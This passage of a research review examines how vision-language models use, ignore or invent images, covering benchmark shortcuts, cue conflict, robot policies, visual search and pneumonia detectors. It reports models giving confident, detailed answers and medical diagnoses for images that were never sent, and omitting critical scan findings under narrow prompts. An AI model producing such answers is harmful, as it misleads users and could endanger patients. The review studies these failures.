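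They applied this to Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, after removing every question that any of the four had answered correctly when shown a blank image. The table shows the range across the models, as percentages of the questions.

| Reason for the wrong answer | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
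| Recognised it, and answered correctly once the question named it | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Recognised it, and was wrong even when the question named it | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

Missing knowledge was usually the largest category, so better vision alone would have left many of these errors uncorrected. But the recognition check is fairly easy because it supplies the name. A model that confirms "pale tussock moth" might not have come up with the name itself, so some errors attributed to missing knowledge may be partly failures of recognition.

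Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the vision-language model answered. Depending on the prediction, GPT-5 repaired a degraded image, identified the subject, named it in the question or supplied relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases, the facts GPT-5 supplied accounted for the largest part of this gain, so the improvement depended heavily on GPT-5's knowledge. The probes were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing facts the vision-language model lacked from facts it had but could not retrieve.

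Earlier studies that Vo and colleagues cite offer an explanation for the retrieval failures. Language models look up facts about a subject in their earlier layers, but a subject shown in a picture becomes identifiable only after those layers. Asking the model to name the subject before answering improves its accuracy, because the name is then in the text when the model starts on the question.

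## Why do some models answer without using the image?

The wording of a question often suggests much of the answer. If someone asks what colour a banana is, "yellow" is a good guess whatever the photograph shows. Researchers call the answer that a model expects from the words alone its language prior. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* recounts that by 2018, models relied on these priors so heavily that researchers built test sets whose usual answers differed from those in training. A more direct test is to ask the question without the image.

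### Images that nobody sent

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, including medical scans, licence plates and satellite photographs. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. GPT-5 scored the responses.

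All the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common test instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro gave the full number of a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in convincing detail.

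The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt asked for a final diagnosis and falsely listed one attached image, which probably made such answers more likely. But an automated system might send this kind of prompt after an image fails to upload. In ordinary chat interfaces, the models detected missing images more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

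A model that produces mirages when it has no image may still use the images it receives. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three kinds of useless image. The model answered as if the image supported the question in 73.9% of cases when the image was blank, 37.5% when it was a different image of the right kind, and 23.7% when it came from an unrelated field. A model that ignored images would have had similar rates for all three. The overall rate was lower for larger versions, at 28.1% with 72 billion parameters compared with 45.0% with 7 billion.

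### What a high score without images proves

Asadi and colleagues next ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks, first without images and then with them.

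| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical expertise) | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 | 20 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 | 20 |

In Asadi and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from images than it scored without them on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1 without images and gained 36.7 points with them. This contradicts their statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without, so better guessing can't explain its lead.

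Lucky guesses inflate the share of accuracy that models keep without the image. The test used only the yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a benchmark about medical scans, and random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 70% with the scans would keep about 71% of that score by guessing.

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompts also required the model to choose an option, so a model that noticed the missing image still had to guess. The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate check, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned patterns, or even questions, from the public datasets.

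A model that cannot process images provides the clearest evidence that some benchmark questions can be guessed without the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, but the experiment did not test whether the other models used the X-rays they received.

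How much an image helps varies widely with the questions. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) on ten question sets. The table shows the models' average accuracy on seven of those sets.

| Collection | Without images (%) | With images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 9 | 84 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 12 | 89 |
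| InfographicVQA | 34 | 88 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays only) | 31 | 67 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61 | 74 |
| MicroVQA | 57 | 60 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41 | 43 |

The models gained 75 points or more on photographs and documents when given the images, so they must use images at least some of the time. The tiny gains at the bottom of the table are partly due to the method, which limited most of the models to 128 tokens per answer. The three models in the earlier table gained between 17 and 40 points on the same MedXpertQA-MM benchmark when they could reason at length. GPT-5.5 returned mostly empty answers without images, so the averages mostly reflect the other four models.

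To make the test fairer, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image. This eliminated about three quarters of the questions on each benchmark in the first table. Lucky guesses alone would have eliminated many of them, since at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones.

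On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the models scored between 67% and 73% with images, which is strong evidence that they use the images. On MicroVQA they scored only 15% to 23%, about chance. Those scores probably understate the models' visual ability, because the filter keeps only questions that each model guessed wrong without the image, so any remaining influence of the language prior makes a wrong answer more likely.

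Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower with this instruction than when they left the image out without mentioning it. They infer that the model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists. The instruction also asked for a written reason, so the difference may come partly from the wording. Either way, this screening misses some questions that a model can answer without the image.

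### How little training may gain from the image

For some questions, the image can reduce a model's training loss only slightly. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits. A model that is certain of the correct answer has a loss of 0, and one that gives it a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit.

Suppose the words of a yes-or-no question make "yes" 99% likely. The best a model can do without the image is to give "yes" a probability of 99% every time. Its average loss is then

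0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

A model that predicts the answer perfectly from the image has a loss of 0, so ignoring the image adds 0.08 bits of loss per answer. The increase is smaller if the image doesn't fully settle the question, because then even the best model has some loss. If the words make one answer 80% likely, ignoring the image adds up to 0.72 bits, and if both answers are equally likely, it adds up to 1 bit.

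Ahmed and colleagues proved the general result in October 2026. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The gap between the lowest loss a model can reach without the image and the lowest it can reach with it is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H measures the average uncertainty about the answer, given the variables after the bar. The difference, I, is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the image adds little, a model that ignores images can come close to the lowest possible loss.

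A few unpredictable questions considerably increase the extra loss from ignoring images. If nine out of ten training questions were 99% predictable and the tenth had two equally likely answers that the image could distinguish, ignoring images would add about 0.17 bits of loss per answer, twice as much as before.

The proof compares the best possible models and doesn't show which model training will produce. Whenever the gap is above zero, the best model does use the image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation keeps training from reaching that model. The language model has already learned from huge amounts of text, so it predicts many answers well from the question alone and leaves little error for the visual part to learn from.

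A model can use images well and still invent one that is missing, so mirages need a further explanation. Ordinary training data pair each question with its own image, so the loss never depends on what the model does with a blank or unrelated one. Ahmed and colleagues propose that in these cases the model answers as if it had the kind of image that usually comes with such a question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro's invented scans so often showed disease.

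One of their experiments fits this account. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers to 44.7% of questions paired with blank or wrong images, and further training only on questions with the correct images raised that rate to 96.4%. But the training answers were typically only a few words long, which may have taught the model to answer briefly whatever the image showed. Instructing the original model to answer directly was enough to raise the rate to 89.9%. Training on blank and wrong images can teach a model to decline to answer instead.

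Information can also reach the language model in a form it has not learned to use. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, argues that a model trained mostly on text extracts mainly what resembles text, even when probes can find the rest. In the speech model Qwen2-Audio, removing five components that carried 97.6% of the variation in the sound representations slightly lowered the loss. This limit depends on the training goal, since training for emotion recognition raised accuracy from 17.3%, about chance for six emotions, to 61.8%. The mismatch was weaker in the image models Billa tested, which were all small and fairly old.

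### Detecting unsupported answers

In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tried to identify such answers from the internal activity of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Since nobody can directly observe whether a model used an image, they ran each question with and without it. They labelled the with-image response mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model declined to answer because the image was missing.

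A probe might learn only which topics tend to go with which label. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question in four ways and trained probes on cases where the rewording alone changed the label. On individual benchmarks, simple probes of the numbers passed between layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. On the same model and benchmark, the probe was 1 to 13 percentage points more accurate than the classifier.

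The probe reached 98% accuracy when it received the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. This result may be partly circular. In the cases labelled as not mirage-like, the model's response without the image is a statement that it cannot answer, and the probe may only be detecting that statement.

The labels are also imperfect, because an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the photograph. A model that correctly identifies a yellow banana from a photograph gives the same answer it would have guessed without one. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages occur either when the model answers straight from the text or when it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They call this a hypothesis and did not test it by altering the model's internal activity.

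*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a separate CLIP encoder, rather than the answering model's internal activity, to check whether the image matches the question. The 14 models tested gave unsupported answers at rates between 57.3% and 75.0%, and the detector reduced the rate to 7.5%. It can detect a blank or unrelated image, but not whether a model used a matching one.

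### Weighing an image against a sentence

Removing the image shows how a model performs without it, but not how much the image influences the answer when the text suggests a different one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (September 2026) measured this influence with cue-conflict tests on six open models. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a line from 0 to 1. An image showed the marker with varying amounts of blur, and a sentence gave its position as an exact value or a range. In the conflict trials, the positions given by the image and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

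The best way to combine two such sources is to rely more on the one with smaller errors. If the typical error is e₁ when using the image alone and e₂ when using the sentence alone, then in the simplest version of the calculation the image should get a weight of

w = e₂² / (e₁² + e₂²)

With errors of 0.03 for the image and 0.06 for the sentence, the image gets a weight of 0.8. If the image indicates 0.40 and the sentence 0.50, the best estimate is 0.42.

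All six models relied more on the image when it was more reliable, but they adjusted less than they should have. The researchers measured this adjustment as a slope, where 1 means a model's weights change as much as the ideal weights and 0 means they don't change. Using a version of the ideal suited to stated ranges, the slopes were 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.43 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.35 for InternVL3.5-8B, 0.25 for Idefics3-8B and 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A model with an average weight of 0.3 on the image may therefore be copying the sentence most of the time and reading the image the rest of the time, without ever blending the two.

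The language prior was weaker in a test with recoloured objects, such as a purple banana. The models reported the colour shown in 64% to 79% of the clear images. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of the correct colour by only 4 to 9 percentage points. As the researchers removed more of the colour from the photographs, the prior's relative influence grew in five of the six models. Weaker visual evidence may help to explain why Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so much worse with the three-legged ostriches, since an extra leg is harder to detect than a large patch of purple.

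Audio models can also favour words over other evidence. The same paper describes a test in which the speaker's voice contradicts the words, for example a young adult saying "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models followed the words 64% of the time.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

In robots, the neglected input is often the text. OpenVLA-OFT is a robot policy, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* tested it on simulated tasks. In one set, ten tasks started from the same scene, so only the instruction identified the task. In another, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the layout already identified it.

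The researchers kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to a different task that was possible there. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, the policy completed the new task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout normally identified the task, it completed the new task in 0% of trials and almost always did the task that usually went with that layout. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made almost no difference in these scenes. A single policy trained on both sets of scenes and two other sets gave nearly the same results, 98% and 0%.

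The same loss argument explains how a policy can learn to ignore the instruction instead of the image. Given the layout, the instruction adds no information about the right action, so ignoring it doesn't increase the training loss. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because their instructions always agree with the layout.

Models don't always ignore a redundant input completely, however. A second policy, π0.5, also followed 97% of swapped instructions where only the words identified the task. Where the layout identified it, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the layout's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. It still relied partly on the instruction, but often failed when the instruction conflicted with the layout.

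The researchers then tried to make the model ignore the instruction. For tasks that shared one scene, they painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task. The base model, OpenVLA, could have learned to follow the square and ignore the words. After this training it still obeyed 92% of conflicting instructions, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the square hardly helped. The model could already use instructions before this training, so it probably had little to gain from learning the squares.

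## Do models fail to report things they can see?

A vision-language model can use an image well and still leave out something important because nobody asked about it. If a hospital's software prompts the model only about a lung nodule, the model may not mention a collapsed lung on the same scan. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured how often this happens by giving models the same cases with a narrow instruction and with an open one.

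### Asking only about the nodule

For each case, Shin scores a response as 1 if it reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. The "inattentional gap" for that case is

gap = score with the open instruction − score with the narrow instruction

The average gap includes only cases with an open score of 1, because a model that never reports a finding may be unable to detect it. If a model reports the finding in 20 of 24 cases when asked openly, but in only 8 of those 20 under the narrow instruction, it omits the finding in the other 12, so its average gap is 12/20, or 60%.

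The main experiment used written descriptions of scans instead of images. Shin paired each of eight nodule descriptions with each of eight critical findings, such as a widened aorta, to make 64 cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model reported the critical finding.

| Model | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | Report only the nodule and nothing else | Report all significant findings |
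|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 0 | About 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 0 | About 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0 | About 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53 | 0 | About 100 |

The zeros are unsurprising because that instruction did not allow the models to mention anything else. The request for a work-up is more informative because it did not include that restriction.

Two language models judged the responses, and a finding counted as reported only if both agreed. They read only the first 1,500 characters, so a warning at the end of a long answer would have counted as an omission. When Shin repeated the work-up request three weeks later and had the judges read the full responses, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported the finding in about 20% of cases, roughly twice the original rate. The Claude figures may be too low for the same reason. In the repeat, the two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up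 but omitted the critical finding in 69% to 75% of cases, and a test that scored only the work-up would have counted those responses as successes.

The omissions depended partly on how much the models wrote. In a subset of 24 cases, models answering one specific question about the nodule wrote an average of 189 characters, and their reporting of the critical finding fell from 100% to nearly zero. With three questions, the answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku 4.5 reported the finding 88% of the time. The OpenAI models still never reported it, so length doesn't fully explain the omissions.

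Shin also gave these 24 cases to three stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the critical finding in at most 9% of cases under either narrow instruction, and GPT-5 never reported it. However, many of GPT-5's responses were empty because its reasoning had used up the output limit, which left only nine usable comparisons for the work-up request. A model that reported the finding a quarter of the time would miss it in all nine cases about 8% of the time. GPT-5's result under the stricter instruction is stronger evidence because it rests on 21 comparisons, but that instruction also banned reporting other findings.

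Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases. The rate was still 96% when the instruction forbade any other finding or safety caveat and said that mentioning one would count as a failure. One response flagged "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers when they train their models. But two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, never reported the finding under the strict instruction, so the developer alone doesn't predict the behaviour.

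The gap was smaller in 36 written driving scenes. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, the four original models also mentioned a hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. Shin attributes the smaller gap to the hazards being more conspicuous than the medical findings.

### A star among the ribs

Shin pasted a yellow star or a translucent disc onto the lungs in 12 chest images, much as Drew and colleagues had hidden a gorilla in a lung scan. The models either counted the pairs of ribs or described everything in the image. The table shows how often they reported the star.

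| Model | Counting ribs (%) | Describing everything (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 88 |

Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the open instruction asked for "anything unexpected or artificial". This sometimes led GPT-4o to report an artificial object that wasn't there. It did so in 36% of the images without one, but never while counting ribs.

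Random variation could also create a gap. The gap can't be negative, because only cases with an open score of 1 are included. A model that reported the star 80% of the time under either instruction, independently at random, would show a gap of 20%. Shin checked for this by looking for the reverse pattern, in which a model reports the object while counting but omits it when asked openly, and found it on none of the X-rays.

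After the experiment, Shin found that two of the images were duplicates and that two others weren't X-rays (one was an anatomical drawing and one a photograph of equipment). On the eight different X-rays that remained, GPT-4o still never reported the star in the counting trials but reported it in 94% of the open ones.

### Obedience or blindness?

A model that leaves out the star while counting ribs may simply be following instructions. Shin replies that instructions cause the human failure too, because viewers miss the gorilla when they are told to count passes. In a medical example that Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. On this view, instructions narrow attention in models as they do in people, so following instructions and narrowed attention aren't rival explanations.

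But Simons and Chabris asked their viewers afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, a step that Shin's experiment lacks. Shin's open instruction came in a separate run, so the result shows that a model can report the star, but not whether the model registered the star while counting. A radiologist who answers only the question asked may have noticed much more. The written cases can't show a failure to see, because the finding was in the prompt as text.

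If a model registers a collapsed lung but leaves it out of its report, a better instruction may be enough to fix the problem. Developers may have to change how the model processes the image if the narrow task keeps it from registering the collapsed lung at all.

The study is also small, and one author designed and ran it. The written cases came from a few templates, the objects in the images were artificial, and no medical experts scored the responses. The two judges, GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested, though excluding Haiku from scoring its own responses changed no rate by more than five percentage points. In a pilot Shin ran with real abnormalities, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it while counting ribs. The pilot produced no reliable figures because the judges disagreed too often and the models refused too many requests.

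### A second model as a check

Shin then tested a possible remedy. GPT-4o mini wrote a narrow report on each of 24 written cases and omitted the critical finding every time. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report along with the original description and told it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It identified the missing finding in all 24 cases.

A checker that raised an alarm every time would do equally well, so Shin also ran it on 24 cases with no critical finding. It raised false alerts in three of them, or 12%. One was an objection to the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and two were objections to the report leaving out reassuring details. None described a nonexistent emergency, but such alerts could still waste a hospital's time if most of its scans contain nothing critical.

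The open question may have contributed more to the recovery than the second model did. GPT-4o mini itself almost always reported the critical finding when given an open question, so sending it a second request might have worked as well. The task was also easy, since each description was a short text with one serious finding besides the nodule. A real scan would be harder because the checker would first have to detect the abnormality.

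### Finding the target and still getting it wrong

Even when a question names an object, a model can look in the right place and answer incorrectly. *PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this inattentional blindness too, and introduces a test called Pinpoint-Bench to measure it. The test has 433 questions about crowded images, such as what colour an umbrella is. The images average 5,500 by 3,516 pixels, and the target covers an average of 0.07% of the image, roughly a square of 116 by 116 pixels. The questions give no hint of where the target is.

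The models tested were agents that could crop and enlarge parts of the image before answering. People had marked the exact outline of every target, so the researchers could check whether any crop included it. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Agent | Found the target | Found it but answered wrongly | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 46.9 | 30.5 | 29.8 |
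| DeepEyes | 20.8 | 10.6 | 39.7 |
| Mini-o3 | 78.5 | 38.3 | 44.3 |
| PixelEyes-4B | 76.9 | 26.6 | 54.7 |

Gong and colleagues suggest measuring blindness as the share of targets found minus accuracy. This gives 34 percentage points for Mini-o3 but minus 19 for DeepEyes, which answered many questions correctly without ever cropping the target. Agents can do this because they start with the whole image and can guess some answers. Qwen3-VL-4B got 46.2% right without a cropping tool, more than Mini-o3 did. The middle column is a better measure because it counts the failures directly.

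Even that column mixes different problems. A target counts as found if a crop contains even one pixel of it, and Mini-o3 tended to make very large crops, in which a tiny object may still have been too small to recognise. PixelEyes avoids this by having a separate model outline the target and then cropping tightly around it. With the same tool, Gemini 3 Flash found 90.0% of the targets, and its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 68.4%. It therefore found the target but still answered wrongly on at least 21.6% of the questions.

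These errors differ from inattentional blindness as psychologists define it, because the object is not unexpected when the model has been asked about it. In one of the published failures, PixelEyes found a clock tower but misread the hour hand. This failure of recognition is closer to the errors with lines and circles described earlier than to inattentional blindness.

### Do odd items pop out?

Psychologists use visual search tasks to study what catches attention. People find a red square among blue ones almost equally fast whether there are five blue squares or fifty, an effect called pop-out. In a conjunction search, such as looking for a red square among blue squares and red circles, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and each extra item slows the search.

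In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) adapted such tasks for vision-language models and compared the models with 90 people. The models had to name the quarter of the image that contained the target, so guessing would give 25%. When the target's colour was unique, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68% and Llama 3.2 90B 55%. Adding up to 99 other items made no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy on this colour task, but its accuracy fell as items were added when it had to tell a 2 from 5s by shape.

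GPT-4o also resembled people in a subtler test with shaded discs that looked like lit spheres. It found the odd sphere more often when that sphere seemed lit from below (73%) than from above (55%). Burden and colleagues think the models learned from photographs that light usually comes from above, which makes an object lit from below stand out.

People and models can get similar results while searching in different ways. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people and three of Google's lighter models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) the same images of up to 256 shapes and asked whether each image included a plain yellow square or cube. The kinds of search that produced more errors in people also tended to produce more in the models. Across 18 kinds of search, the rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean exactly the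 same order.

However, the models behaved very differently from people when they struggled. In the hardest search, among three-dimensional objects, they missed up to 79% of the targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there. In an easier search with 256 items, they rarely missed the target but reported an absent one more than half the time. They seemed to fall back on one answer when the image became too complex. People were slower but more accurate when the target was absent.

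When the researchers replaced some of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles, people did better, probably because they could ignore everything blue and had fewer yellow shapes to check. The models did worse. They answered in a single pass, so they could not narrow the search and look again.

Newer models that reason before answering avoid some of these limits. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. Wick treated the number of reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of human search time. GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens per added letter when the target was present and 3 when it was absent. People slow down more when the target is absent, by 26 milliseconds per item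 compared with 9 when it is present, because they have to check more of the display to rule it out.

Visual tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for models. People quickly notice a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they can also quickly tell when there isn't one. When shown only vertical bars and asked whether any was tilted, Opus 4.8 answered correctly in 51 of 100 trials. In the others, it reported a tilted bar that wasn't there. GPT-5.5 made no errors but used far more tokens than in the reverse task, which asked about a vertical bar among tilted ones. The two questions used different words, so the difficulty may not be purely visual.

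### Small differences and the words for them

Pop-out also depends on how different the odd item is. In *OddGridBench*, Weng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed models grids of 25 to 81 icons that were identical except for one, which had a slightly different colour, size, angle or position. The models had to give the odd icon's row and column. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 2%.

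| | Colour | Size | Rotation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85.0 | 39.5 | 52.5 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5 | 9.5 | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 56.5 | 9.5 | 21.0 | 5.0 |

In some of these errors, the model stated the location wrongly. When Weng and colleagues allowed small errors in the row and column, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 49% to 61% and InternVL3.5-38B's from 27% to 53%. A model may therefore detect the odd icon but miscount the rows, much as models lost track of their position when copying coloured grids.

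*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduces SalBench, a test with a similar complication. Models had to choose which features from a list, such as colour, focus or pattern, set one object apart from the others. The scores, out of 100, combine how many of the right features a model chose with how many wrong ones it added. GPT-4o scored 47.6 on photographs and 89.2 on simple computer-made images, and Claude Sonnet scored 48.2 and 86.7.

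Despite the paper's title, much of the models' difficulty with photographs seems to lie in working out or naming what makes the odd object different. Another version of the test marked the object with a red box, which should have helped a model that had overlooked it. Claude Sonnet's score on photographs rose only to 53.9, and GPT-4o's fell to 42.6. The low scores without the box therefore don't show that the models failed to notice the object.

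### How far the likeness to people holds

In both Shin's results and the gorilla experiment, a narrow task sharply reduces reports of something that the same model, or other people, would readily report without that task. The causes are probably different. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, and attention further limits what they notice. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in their search task, where people did best with targets near the centre of the screen, while the target's position made almost no difference to the models.

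If the commercial models work like the open ones described earlier and receive the image before the instruction, the star on the X-ray produces the same image tokens whether the model is asked to count ribs or describe everything. The instruction can affect only how the language model uses those tokens. Opus 4.8's remark about the nodule-only request suggests that a model can also take account of an unrequested finding and decide whether to mention it, which a person who hasn't noticed the gorilla can't do.

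A direct test would compare an open model's internal activity as it counts the ribs on the same X-ray with and without the star. If the star left no trace in the activity that leads to the answer, the instruction would have filtered it out early, which would be closer to human inattentional blindness. A clear trace would mean that the model had registered the star but left it out of the report. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed anything unusual would be less direct and wouldn't settle the matter, because the model can use the image again to answer, whereas a person can't replay the video.

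## Where have these failures appeared in medicine, driving and robotics?

Medicine has the best-documented cases, because hospitals keep large collections of labelled images that researchers can re-examine. The evidence for cars comes mostly from crash investigations, and the evidence for robots mostly from laboratory experiments.

### A pneumonia detector and the hospitals it learned from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested it on new X-rays from both places and on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network.

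They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on X-rays from the two hospitals it had trained on and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH collection, about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If you draw one X-ray of each kind at random, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time. A rule that ignores what the X-rays show and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all those pairs right. It also gets half of the 25% in which both X-rays come from the same hospital, for a total of about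 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

The pooled score of 0.931 therefore seems to have exaggerated the network's ability to detect pneumonia. When the researchers tested the same network on each training hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it apparently detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana, where it scored 0.815. The Indiana figure is also rough, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

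A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital. Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored one set of X-rays with inverted colours.

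None of this proves that the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on five groups of patients, each with 10,000 people from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every group 5% had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
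|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, the network did equally well at its training hospitals and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's scores rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana scores are too imprecise to show how much real skill the network lost, but the widening gap is strong evidence of a shortcut.

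### COVID-19 detectors and marks outside the lungs

This problem was even more extreme in 2020, when many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their negative X-rays from another. Anything that differed between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

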